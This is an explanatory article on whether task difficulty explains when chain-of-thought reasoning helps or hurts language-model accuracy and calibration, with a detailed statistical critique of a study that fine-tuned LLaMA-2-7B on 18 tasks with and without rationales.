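# Does task difficulty explain when reasoning helps or hurts a model's accuracy and calibration?

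## Reasoning, accuracy, calibration and task difficulty

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, such as the sums in a word problem. This intermediate text is called the model's reasoning, or chain of thought. Reasoning improves accuracy on some tasks, especially in mathematics, and reduces it on others. It also changes how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

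Task difficulty is a common explanation for this mixed record. On this account, reasoning helps with hard problems because it lets the model work through steps it could not manage all at once, but with easy problems it mostly adds chances to make mistakes. Testing this explanation requires care because "with reasoning" can refer to several different comparisons and nobody can observe difficulty directly.

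### Three comparisons

The cleanest comparison tests one model on the same questions with and without reasoning, either by adding an instruction to think step by step or by turning on the thinking mode that many recent models offer. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same, so a change in accuracy comes from what the model writes before it answers.

However, a model can still reason when thinking is switched off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model with such a switch, on competition mathematics problems. It solved 63% of them with thinking on and 24% with thinking off. But with thinking off, its answers still averaged about 4,060 tokens, against 1,730 for an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode, and included words like "wait" that suggest a model is checking its work. Across three sizes of Qwen3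 and three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), a second model used as a judge detected reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers given with thinking off. A study that relies on the switch may therefore compare a lot of reasoning with somewhat less, and understate the effect of reasoning. Switching thinking off also doesn't undo the training that taught a model to reason. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's Claude, because outsiders cannot test the base version that lacks this training.

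Another comparison uses fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, for each of 18 tasks. One version learned from questions, rationales (short written chains of reasoning) and answers, and the other from questions and answers alone (label-only fine-tuning). They attributed the pattern they found to task difficulty. The versions differ in their weights as well as in what they write, so a gap between them could come from the training, from the reasoning at test time, or from both.

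The least controlled comparison is between a reasoning model and a different, ordinary model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) uses "reasoning model" to describe behaviour, meaning a model that emits a separate stream of reasoning tokens before its visible answer. This leaves open whether other models can reason. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, with six chat models, the smallest an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The groups differ in size and training. The researchers also asked every model to work step by step on five of the six question sets, so the chat models reasoned too, and the presence of reasoning cannot be the only difference between the groups.

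Comparing different models can give a different result from switching thinking on and off within the same model. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional-support conversations, and a comparison between models suggested that reasoning hurt. They withdrew that finding after switching thinking on and off within 11 models. None got significantly worse with thinking on, and the pooled change was +0.17 points on 1-to-10 scales (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57). The two kinds of comparison can also give opposite results on the same dataset. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures how well agreement among a model's repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones. The version without thinking did better on this measure in all four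 matched pairs, but the reasoning models were very slightly ahead when results were averaged between models.

How a researcher induces reasoning also matters. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the thinking variant of Qwen3 scored about 5 percentage points higher than the standard one, but Llama 3.1's score fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when it was instructed to reason first.

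### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its own answer, and researchers read it in three main ways:

- They ask the model to state a number, such as 80%.
- They take the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them.
- They ask the same question several times and count how many of the answers agree. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers per question, so seven matching answers meant a confidence of 0.7.

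These readings can disagree, and reasoning affects them differently. Michael and colleagues found that a phrase like "the answer should be C" in the reasoning raises the token probability of C at the end, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that reasoning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in the large majority of settings but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 settings that allowed a comparison. A number that the model states before reasoning concerns its chance of solving the question, whereas a number stated afterwards concerns one particular answer, so *CALIBER* (2026) trains the two against separate targets.

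Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that is right only 70% of the time can be perfectly calibrated if it always reports 70% confidence. They found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Evidence on calibration therefore has to come largely from separate studies.

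The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. Lower is better. Ten bins are common, but three are enough to show the arithmetic for an imaginary model that answers 100 questions:

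| Answers in bin | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus mean accuracy over all the answers, which for this model is 0.79 − 0.73, or 0.06. The two figures differ because the model is underconfident in the bottom bin, which adds to the ECE but offsets some of the overconfidence in other bins.

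A low ECE is weaker evidence than it looks. If the same model gave every answer a confidence of 0.73, equal to its accuracy, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point. ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins. Because accuracy is a term in the formula, a change in accuracy can change the ECE even if confidence stays the same. This is a case of the shared-term problem, in which one measurement enters both of the quantities being compared.

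Task difficulty affects calibration as well as accuracy. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

### Stand-ins for difficulty

Since difficulty is not open to direct observation, researchers use a difficulty proxy, a quantity that they can measure in its place. Six are in regular use:

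- the length of the reasoning that a model writes for a question, on the assumption that harder questions take more steps;
- a model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning;
- the success rate, meaning the share of repeated attempts at a question that a given model gets right;
- a difficulty score from item response theory, a method borrowed from educational testing;
- the size of a constructed problem, such as the number of disks in a puzzle;
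- labels from people, such as the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, or the experts' ratings in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Item response theory (IRT) needs some explanation. It starts from a table that shows which test-takers got which questions right, and it estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the probability that model $j$ solves question $i$ depends only on the difference between the model's ability $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty $b_i$:

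$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most likely.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer IRT to a plain average of failures because, they argue, it matters which models fail a question, as well as how many. But if every model has tried every question equally often, one-parameter IRT ranks the questions in the same order as a plain average. It helps more when different models have answered different questions, and it puts ability and difficulty on a common scale. It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability across the whole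 question set.

The number of models used to estimate question difficulty varies widely between studies. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per question. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses results from a public leaderboard for more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. It fits each dataset separately, so its difficulty scores are comparable only within a dataset and cannot be used to tell whether a mathematics question is harder than a science question.

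The phrase "label-based difficulty" is confusing because it can refer either to the difficulty levels that people assign to questions or to how well a model does after training on answer labels (the correct answers) alone. A question can be hard in one sense and easy in the other. Zhu and colleagues used the second sense, taking lower accuracy in their label-only models as a sign of a harder task.

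*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) develops a more elaborate version of the model-based meaning of difficulty, based on how much information a model can use. The method fine-tunes a model twice, once on the questions with their answers and once on the answers with a blank in place of each question. It then measures, in bits, how much seeing the question raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, on average. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 is a gain of one bit. Higher values mean the dataset is easier for that model. Encrypting the questions would remove none of their information, but the model could no longer use it, so the measure would drop.

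### What a valid proxy has to do

Social scientists have long faced the same problem with intelligence and personality. They call these constructs, meaning theoretical quantities that no instrument measures directly. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it supports claims about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the articles introducing them offered evidence of validity. Difficulty proxies need the same scrutiny, which leads to five requirements.

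A proxy for task difficulty should be measured separately from the outcome it is meant to explain. If the proxy is a model's accuracy without reasoning, and the same test run is also the baseline for the model's gain from reasoning, chance errors in that run will make the proxy and the gain correlate.

The link between a proxy for difficulty and the effect of reasoning should also hold within one kind of task as well as across kinds. Otherwise it may come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both. Suppose that reasoning averages 200 words on five sets of arithmetic problems and raises accuracy by 40 points on each. On five sets of film reviews, which the model has to classify as positive or negative, it averages 60 words and doesn't change accuracy. Over all ten sets, length predicts the gain very well. Yet within the arithmetic sets, longer reasoning might bring no extra gain.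 Arithmetic takes space to write out and also benefits from written intermediate results, so the kind of task could produce the whole pattern. Output format can also be a confounder. Bean and colleagues point out that 21% of the benchmarks require a particular format, and an easy question will look hard if the model gets the format wrong.

Different proxies for difficulty should agree, a property that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), following older literature, calls convergent validity. They often don't. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH.

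A good proxy for difficulty should predict results that were not used to build it. The IRT scores of Kordi and colleagues did this well. Qwen3 models, which were not used to estimate the scores, became steadily less accurate from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. Human labels predicted accuracy poorly in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), where annotators marked 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell in that order for only 3 of 12 models.

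Ideally, an experimenter can also change the difficulty and leave everything else alone. Michael and colleagues did this by asking models to guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A narrower window makes the task harder without changing the subject or the form of the answer. However, the task is rather odd, and they accept that their results might not carry over to other tasks.

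## A study of 18 fine-tuning tasks that credits difficulty

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 18 tasks, with and without rationales, and concluded that a task's "intrinsic difficulty" drives the effect of rationales on both accuracy and calibration. The study appeared in the *Findings* volume of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025, but a note on the preprint dates the work to January 2024. Its main models, LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are from 2023, so the individual scores are a poor guide to current systems. The study is still useful because they tried several difficulty proxies on the same results and reported the one that failed.

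### How the experiment worked

The 18 datasets fall into seven categories:

- mathematical reasoning: MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K, all sets of school-level problems;
- common sense: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA, and CREAK (true-or-false statements about real and fictional things);
- sentiment and topic: CR and SST-2 (is this text positive or negative?), TREC (what is this question about?) and AGNews (what is this news item about?);
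- paraphrase: PAWS and QQP, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same;
- natural language inference: CommitmentBank and ANLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another;
- word sense: WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences;
- coreference: Winogrande, where it chooses which of two people or things fills a blank.

For each dataset the researchers built a training set of 20,000 examples. They gave GPT-3.5 a question, asked it to think step by step, and kept the rationale only if it ended in the right answer. If it didn't, they tried again, up to ten times. They then trained the rationale and label-only versions of LLaMA-2-7B with the same settings. At test time they sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one as the model's answer, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence.

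The filter on rationales is stricter for some tasks than for others. On a question with two options, a model guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so a bad rationale can easily pass the filter. A bad rationale for a word problem seldom produces the right number by luck. The training rationales may therefore have been better for the arithmetic sets than for the yes-or-no tasks, regardless of difficulty.

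Zhu and colleagues did check the quality of the rationales. They had GPT-4o, a stronger model, rate 20 from each dataset, and it rated only one of the 360 unhelpful. A human checker overruled that rating. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer with each rationale and only had to judge whether the steps helped to reach it, which is an easy test to pass. The one unhelpful rating also looks reasonable. A reviewer had written that a bundled program was unnecessary because another program was so easy to use, and the rationale treated this as a sign of a bad experience.

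### What happened to accuracy and calibration

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks when the model learned from rationales, including by 9.2 percentage points on QQP. It rose by more than 40 points on each of the four arithmetic sets, including by 50.9 on GSM8K, and by less on the two ARC sets. The count of 11 includes every drop, even one of 0.2 points on CR, so it overstates how often rationales substantially reduced accuracy.

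Calibration improved more often than accuracy did. On 12 of the 18 tasks, ECE was lower after training on rationales than after label-only fine-tuning. For the five tasks with the largest improvements, the researchers also measured the ECE of LLaMA-2-7B before any fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, with rationale | Label-only fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
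| GSM8K | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
| ASDiv | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding the harm that label-only fine-tuning did to calibration. Label-only fine-tuning raised the average ECE on these five tasks from 0.122 to 0.506, while the model fine-tuned on rationales ended at 0.059. The model without fine-tuning already had an ECE of 0.105 when it wrote rationales, and MultiArith was the only task where the model fine-tuned on rationales clearly beat it.

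Zhu and colleagues suggest a mechanism for this but did not test it. Training keeps reducing the loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to the training text) even after the model gets an answer right. With a one-letter answer, the only way to do so is to make the model more confident in that letter. With a rationale, training can reduce the loss on a longer text instead.

The gains in accuracy and in calibration moved together. If $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy with rationales minus the accuracy without, and $\Delta\mathrm{ECE}$ is the fall in ECE, so that a positive value means better calibration, the 18 tasks lie close to this line:

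$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE}=0.7479\,\Delta\mathrm{Acc}+0.0456$$

The correlation is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. For GSM8K, the fitted line predicts a fall in ECE of 0.43, and the actual fall was 0.54. For QQP, it predicts a rise of 0.02, and the actual rise was 0.03. The researchers took the close fit as a sign that a single cause, difficulty, affects both quantities. But accuracy is a term in ECE, so some of the fit may come from how ECE is calculated.

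### The three proxies and their correlations

The idea that difficulty matters came from a pattern in the results. ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, gained more from rationales than ARC-Easy. This is the study's best comparison within one kind of task, but it covers only one pair of tasks. To test the idea across all 18 tasks, the researchers tried three numerical measures of difficulty.

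For each dataset, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write ten rationales for each of 100 test questions, then averaged the length of the 1,000 rationales. People think for longer about harder problems, and the researchers proposed that the same holds for language models.

**Length of LLaMA-2's rationales.** They repeated the measurement with the untuned LLaMA-2-7B. This model was not trained to follow instructions, so they first showed it three worked examples. The examples came from three other tasks, chosen at random, so that the model would not copy the usual length for the task being measured. An example for GSM8K could still come from another arithmetic dataset.

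**Label-only accuracy.** They took the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on answers alone, and counted a task as harder the lower this was.

The table gives each proxy's correlation with the gains from rationales, with signs set so that a positive number means larger gains on harder tasks. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which GPT-3.5 answered the test questions with and without rationales, but with no fine-tuning.

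| Proxy | Accuracy gain, fine-tuning | ECE gain, fine-tuning | Accuracy gain, prompting | ECE gain, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 rationale length | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA-2 rationale length | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Label-only accuracy | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Two of the proxies fit the difficulty account, but one does not fit it at all. Zhu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a bias in GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published its fine-tuning data for the model, which may include mathematics questions like those in GSM8K, and such questions could change the length of the model's rationales.

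It is hard to tell whether they had this worry before they saw the correlation of 0.001. They raise it when they introduce the LLaMA-2 lengths, before presenting any correlations, but they may have done the work in a different order, and they mention no plan fixed in advance. They also validated rationale length against an established difficulty measure when they introduced the GPT-3.5 version, which suggests that they originally meant to use that version as their proxy. Their explanation may still be right. They could have tested it by leaving out the arithmetic sets, or by comparing GPT-3.5's rationales for published problems with those for newly written ones, but they report neither test. Without such a test, it is equally possible that rationale length doesn't measure difficulty and that the LLaMA-2 lengths correlate with the gain for some other reason, such as the space that arithmetic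 takes to write out.

Label-only accuracy has the highest correlations, but the researchers also subtract it to calculate the accuracy gain. The prompting experiment avoids this shared-term problem because it measures GPT-3.5's gain while still using LLaMA-2's accuracy as the proxy for difficulty. There, the correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that difficulty matters less under prompting. It could equally reflect the loss of the shared term, or that a task can be hard for LLaMA-2 without being hard for GPT-3.5. The 0.60 correlation is statistically significant, so there is still some relation between LLaMA-2's accuracy and GPT-3.5's gain.

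The researchers turned the two successful proxies into formulas for deciding when rationales are worth using:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}=0.0029\times\text{length}-0.5567$$

$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}=0.8031\times\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{label-only}}+0.6730$$

By the length formula, rationales start to help once LLaMA-2's average length passes 192, and every further 100 units of length add 29 points. The accuracy formula must contain a sign error. As printed, it predicts that a task with 90% label-only accuracy would gain 140 points, which is impossible. The corresponding graph has a reversed accuracy axis, which probably explains the missing minus sign. A slope of −0.8031 gives sensible predictions, with a gain of 51 points for a task at 20% label-only accuracy and no gain at about 84%.

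The researchers tested the formulas on two datasets they had not used to fit them. In SUBJ, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is subjective or objective, and in CoinFlip it works out which side of a coin is up after a series of possible flips. They plotted both on their graphs as confirmation but gave no predicted or measured values. The test was also easy, because anyone who expected rationales to help with step-by-step problems but not with classification would have made the same predictions without any measure of difficulty.

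### Usable information as a check on length

Zhu and colleagues' only evidence that rationale length measures difficulty was a correlation of 0.895 between length and usable information on seven datasets, one from each category.

Usable information, as Ethayarajh and colleagues define it, is the amount by which seeing the question reduces a model's uncertainty about the answer:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

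Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $\mathcal V$ the type of model. Each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is an average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced this framework, which adapts information theory to observers with limited computing power.

Higher values mean an easier dataset, and researchers still interpret the measure this way. In *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement between Reddit moderators, a higher value for a comment means it is easier to classify, and a negative value means it is hard or misleading.

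These are the seven pairs of values:

| Dataset | Usable information | Average rationale length |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.222 | 176.1 |
| ANLI | −0.0013 | 202.7 |
| PAWS | 0.0011 | 232.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0014 | 254.8 |
| WiC | 0.0023 | 231.3 |
| Winogrande | 0.0044 | 233.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.178 | 339.7 |

Zhu and colleagues cite the positive correlation as evidence that longer rationales go with harder datasets. Under the original definition, however, higher values mean easier datasets, with GSM8K the easiest of the seven and SST-2 the hardest, so a positive correlation means that longer rationales go with easier datasets. They may have reversed the sign so that higher values meant harder datasets, which would make the correlation fit their argument, but they mention no reversal.

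The sizes of the values are also odd, and reversing the signs would not fix that. True usable information cannot be negative, because a model can always ignore the question. An estimate can be negative, for instance when a model has overfitted (learned quirks of its training data instead of a general pattern). SST-2 is clearly negative as printed, and GSM8K would be if the signs were reversed. The other five values are within 0.005 of zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured 0.724 bits for a hate-speech dataset with BERT, a much smaller and older model. When they gave BERT only the opening sentence of each question in an inference dataset, which they describe as useless on its own, it still got an average of 0.032 bits for one of the three answers. Taken literally, the five values near zero mean that the model learned almost nothing from the questions.

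That is implausible for a fine-tuned model that classifies text well, and it suggests a problem with the calculation. Overfitting is one possible cause, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that usable information drops sharply when a model trains for too long, even while its accuracy barely changes. GSM8K's open-ended answers are another difficulty, because the method needs a probability distribution over possible answers and its inventors left open-ended text to future work. Zhu and colleagues do not describe how they handled this.

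The correlation also depends heavily on two datasets, SST-2 and GSM8K. Without them it falls from 0.895 to 0.54, which is far from significant with five data points. Removing ANLI as well brings it to −0.36. The order of the middle datasets probably means little, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that which questions are hard varies more from model to model when a dataset contains little usable information.

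Zhu and colleagues give no unit for these lengths and don't state which model wrote the rationales, although they use the check to support the GPT-3.5 lengths. Rationales for WiC and Winogrande average 231 and 233 in this comparison, but 55 and 32 in another of their experiments. If the higher figures do belong to GPT-3.5, they further weaken the case for difficulty, because the only proxy with any outside validation would be the one that had no relation to the accuracy gain. GSM8K would also have the longest GPT-3.5 rationales of the seven tasks by a wide margin, so familiarity with its questions can't have made it look easy.

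### Why rationales did harm

Zhu and colleagues tested whether rationales hurt accuracy simply by putting a lot of text between the question and the answer. On three tasks where rationales had lowered accuracy (WiC, QQP and Winogrande), they replaced every rationale with a row of numbered filler tokens as long as the average rationale for that task. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only fine-tuning. They concluded that the meaning of the rationales caused the harm, not the format or the extra computation.

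However, the fillers are also easier to predict than real rationales. Training usually averages the loss over all the tokens in the target text, and a one-token answer after a 55-token rationale is under 2% of those tokens, so the model can learn mostly to imitate the rationale and very little about the answer. Fillers come in the same order every time, so the model soon predicts them perfectly, and nearly all the remaining loss then comes from the answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether rationales do harm through their content or by reducing the answer's share of the loss. It also included no task on which rationales helped, so it leaves open whether the gains in arithmetic depend on content.

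The researchers next read 100 cases in which the model trained on rationales was wrong and the label-only model was right:

- In 57% the reasoning was illogical. One Winogrande question says that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because "_" wakes up late. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up because the *other* person wakes up late, and answered Hunter.
- In 18% it was sensible but missed the point. A news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference belonged under science and technology, but the model dwelt on the company's decision and chose business.
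- In 23% it was trivial and only repeated the question. Asked to classify a question about which position Willie Davis played in baseball, the model restated it and chose "entity" when the right label was "human being".
- In 2% the answer contradicted the reasoning.

Only the trivial rationales clearly match the idea that easy tasks don't need reasoning. The researchers link them to simple formats such as sentiment and topic classification, where a model can go straight to the answer. But they describe the questions in the off-topic cases as naturally difficult for models. That makes 75% of the errors failures of reasoning, as one would expect from a weak model on questions that are too hard for it. The sample contains only cases where rationales did harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often a rationale corrected an answer.

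A smaller experiment supports this. The researchers gave a model progressively more of a rationale and sampled 100 answers at each stage to measure its accuracy. In the example they show, accuracy mostly fluctuated and then jumped once, near the words that gave the answer away, rather than rising gradually as they had expected.

### Repeats on other models

Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the study by training Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-2-13B on six of the datasets, and rationales again lowered accuracy on some of them. The gains in accuracy and calibration were again nearly linearly related, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.994, although the slopes differed. The overall pattern was the same when they used rationales from two newer models, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, when they used prompts from two other people, and when they trained on several tasks at once.

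They also searched for better training settings on three datasets. GSM8K still gained 50.9 points, and CR still barely changed. The loss on QQP shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, so about half of the original harm came from the choice of settings. These repeats support the findings that rationales sometimes hurt and that accuracy and calibration move together. They did not test the difficulty proxies in any of the fine-tuning repeats, so the evidence for a relation with difficulty under fine-tuning comes from one model.

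The researchers also cite OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model whose strengths lay mainly in mathematics and code. As they say, this is consistent with their results, but it is equally consistent with an explanation based on the kind of task.

Later work confirms that fine-tuning on rationales can hurt performance, but the harm doesn't closely track task difficulty. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese language-understanding tasks such as reading comprehension and topic classification. In the main results, models that learned to write a rationale before the answer did worse at every size than models trained only on labels. The gap averaged 12.1 points over five tasks for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 8.5 for the 7-billion one and 4.4 for the 32-billion one.

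These tasks were easier for larger models, with label-only accuracy rising from 73% to 91%. If rationales hurt most where a task is easy for the model, the gap should have grown, but it shrank by almost two thirds. Larger models presumably also reason better, which a single scale of difficulty doesn't capture. The formula based on LLaMA-2 lengths links longer rationales to larger gains, but the task with the longest rationales had the largest loss at all three sizes (21.1 points for the 7-billion model). However, there were only five tasks, and none involved arithmetic.

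Shi and colleagues also separated the effect of training on rationales from that of reasoning at test time. They trained models to give answers and rationales as separate outputs and calculated the loss for each separately, so that long rationales would not outweigh short answers. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.8% when asked to answer directly, slightly above the 88.5% from label-only training, but 81.8% when asked to reason first. Learning from the rationales therefore didn't lower the score on these tasks, but writing them out before answering lowered it by seven points. When the researchers pooled the loss for the two kinds of output, the direct-answer score was 87.0%, which is consistent with long rationales diluting the training signal.

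A newer model gives a similar result on images. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to detect harmful content in four datasets and scored it with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives every class equal weight. Adding rationales to the labels raised the score from 60.4 to 61.9 on the dataset where label-only training did worst, as the difficulty account would predict. On the other three, the score fell from 66.0 to 54.3, from 74.2 to 38.3 and from about 90 to 78.4. The largest drop was on a dataset with a mid-range label-only score. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts and sound reasoning instead of having it copy rationales, beat label-only fine-tuning on all four datasets. The questions were equally hard under both methods of teaching reasoning, so the difference must come from how the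 model learned to reason.

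## How much of that result follows from the arithmetic of the measures

The best evidence for the difficulty explanation in the 18-task study is the correlation of 0.93 between low label-only accuracy and a large accuracy gain from rationales. But label-only accuracy is used to calculate that gain, so the two can be strongly correlated even if label-only accuracy is unrelated to accuracy with rationales.

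### Why gains shrink as the starting point rises

Let $A$ be the label-only accuracy on a task and $B$ the accuracy with rationales, so that the gain is $B-A$. Suppose both accuracies for each task were drawn independently at random. A task with an $A$ of 10% would almost always show a gain, because nearly any value of $B$ would be higher. A task with an $A$ of 90% would almost always show a loss. A graph of the gains against $A$ would therefore suggest that rationales help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones, even though the draws did not depend on difficulty.

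The size of this effect depends only on how much the two accuracies vary between tasks. Write $\mathrm{sd}$ for the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If $A$ and $B$ are independent, the covariance of $A$ with the gain is $-\mathrm{sd}(A)^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$r(A,\,B-A)=\frac{-\mathrm{sd}(A)^2}{\mathrm{sd}(A)\sqrt{\mathrm{sd}(A)^2+\mathrm{sd}(B)^2}}=-\frac{\mathrm{sd}(A)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{sd}(A)^2+\mathrm{sd}(B)^2}}$$

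With equal spreads, this is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or −0.71. If $A$ varies twice as much as $B$, it is −0.89.

*Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (Tennant, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) credits the −0.71 result to a 1962 paper by P. D. Oldham. This effect has misled medical researchers in particular. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, the patients who started with the highest pressure had the largest falls, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reports that the link disappeared under a more suitable analysis. The claim that rationales help most on the hardest tasks has the same form as the claim about these drugs.

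### What the published line implies

Zhu and colleagues left the sign error in their accuracy formula uncorrected in the ACL version. With a negative slope, the gain is $0.6730-0.8031A$, and adding $A$ gives a line for the accuracy with rationales:

$$B=0.6730+0.1969\,A$$

A task that starts at 10% ends near 69%, and one that starts at 90% ends near 85%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to about 16.

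The study plots the label-only accuracies but doesn't list them. Their spread relative to the other quantities follows from the fitted line and the correlation. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the gains is 0.8031/0.9295 = 0.86 times that of $A$. Since $B$ is $A$ plus the gain, the rule for the variance of a sum then gives a standard deviation for $B$ of about 0.37 times that of $A$ and a correlation of 0.53 between $A$ and $B$.

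At that ratio of spreads, the correlation between label-only accuracy $A$ and the gain would be −0.94 if $A$ were independent of accuracy with rationales. Zhu and colleagues found a marginally weaker correlation, −0.93, and took it as support for the difficulty explanation.

A more general formula covers accuracies that are not independent. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, give it for patients' scores before and after recovery. With $k=\mathrm{sd}(B)/\mathrm{sd}(A)$ and $\rho$ for the correlation between $A$ and $B$, it is:

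$$r(A,\,B-A)=\frac{k\rho-1}{\sqrt{1+k^2-2k\rho}}$$

Whatever the value of $\rho$, the result can never be weaker than $-\sqrt{1-k^2}$. For these 18 tasks, that limit is also −0.93:

| Correlation between label-only accuracy and the gain | Value |
|---|---|
| Reported, with the sign for accuracy instead of difficulty | −0.93 |
| If the two accuracies were independent | −0.94 |
| Weakest possible at this ratio of spreads | −0.93 |

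So the high correlation reflects a single fact, that accuracies with rationales lie much closer together than label-only accuracies do.

Hope and colleagues examined the claim that most stroke patients recover a fixed share of the function they have lost. In one set of 30 patients, leaving out seven who did not fit this rule strengthened the correlation between initial score and recovery from −0.49 to −0.95. Yet the correlation between initial and final scores fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75. Leaving them out had reduced the ratio of spreads from 0.88 to 0.36, which is almost the same as the ratio in the rationale study.

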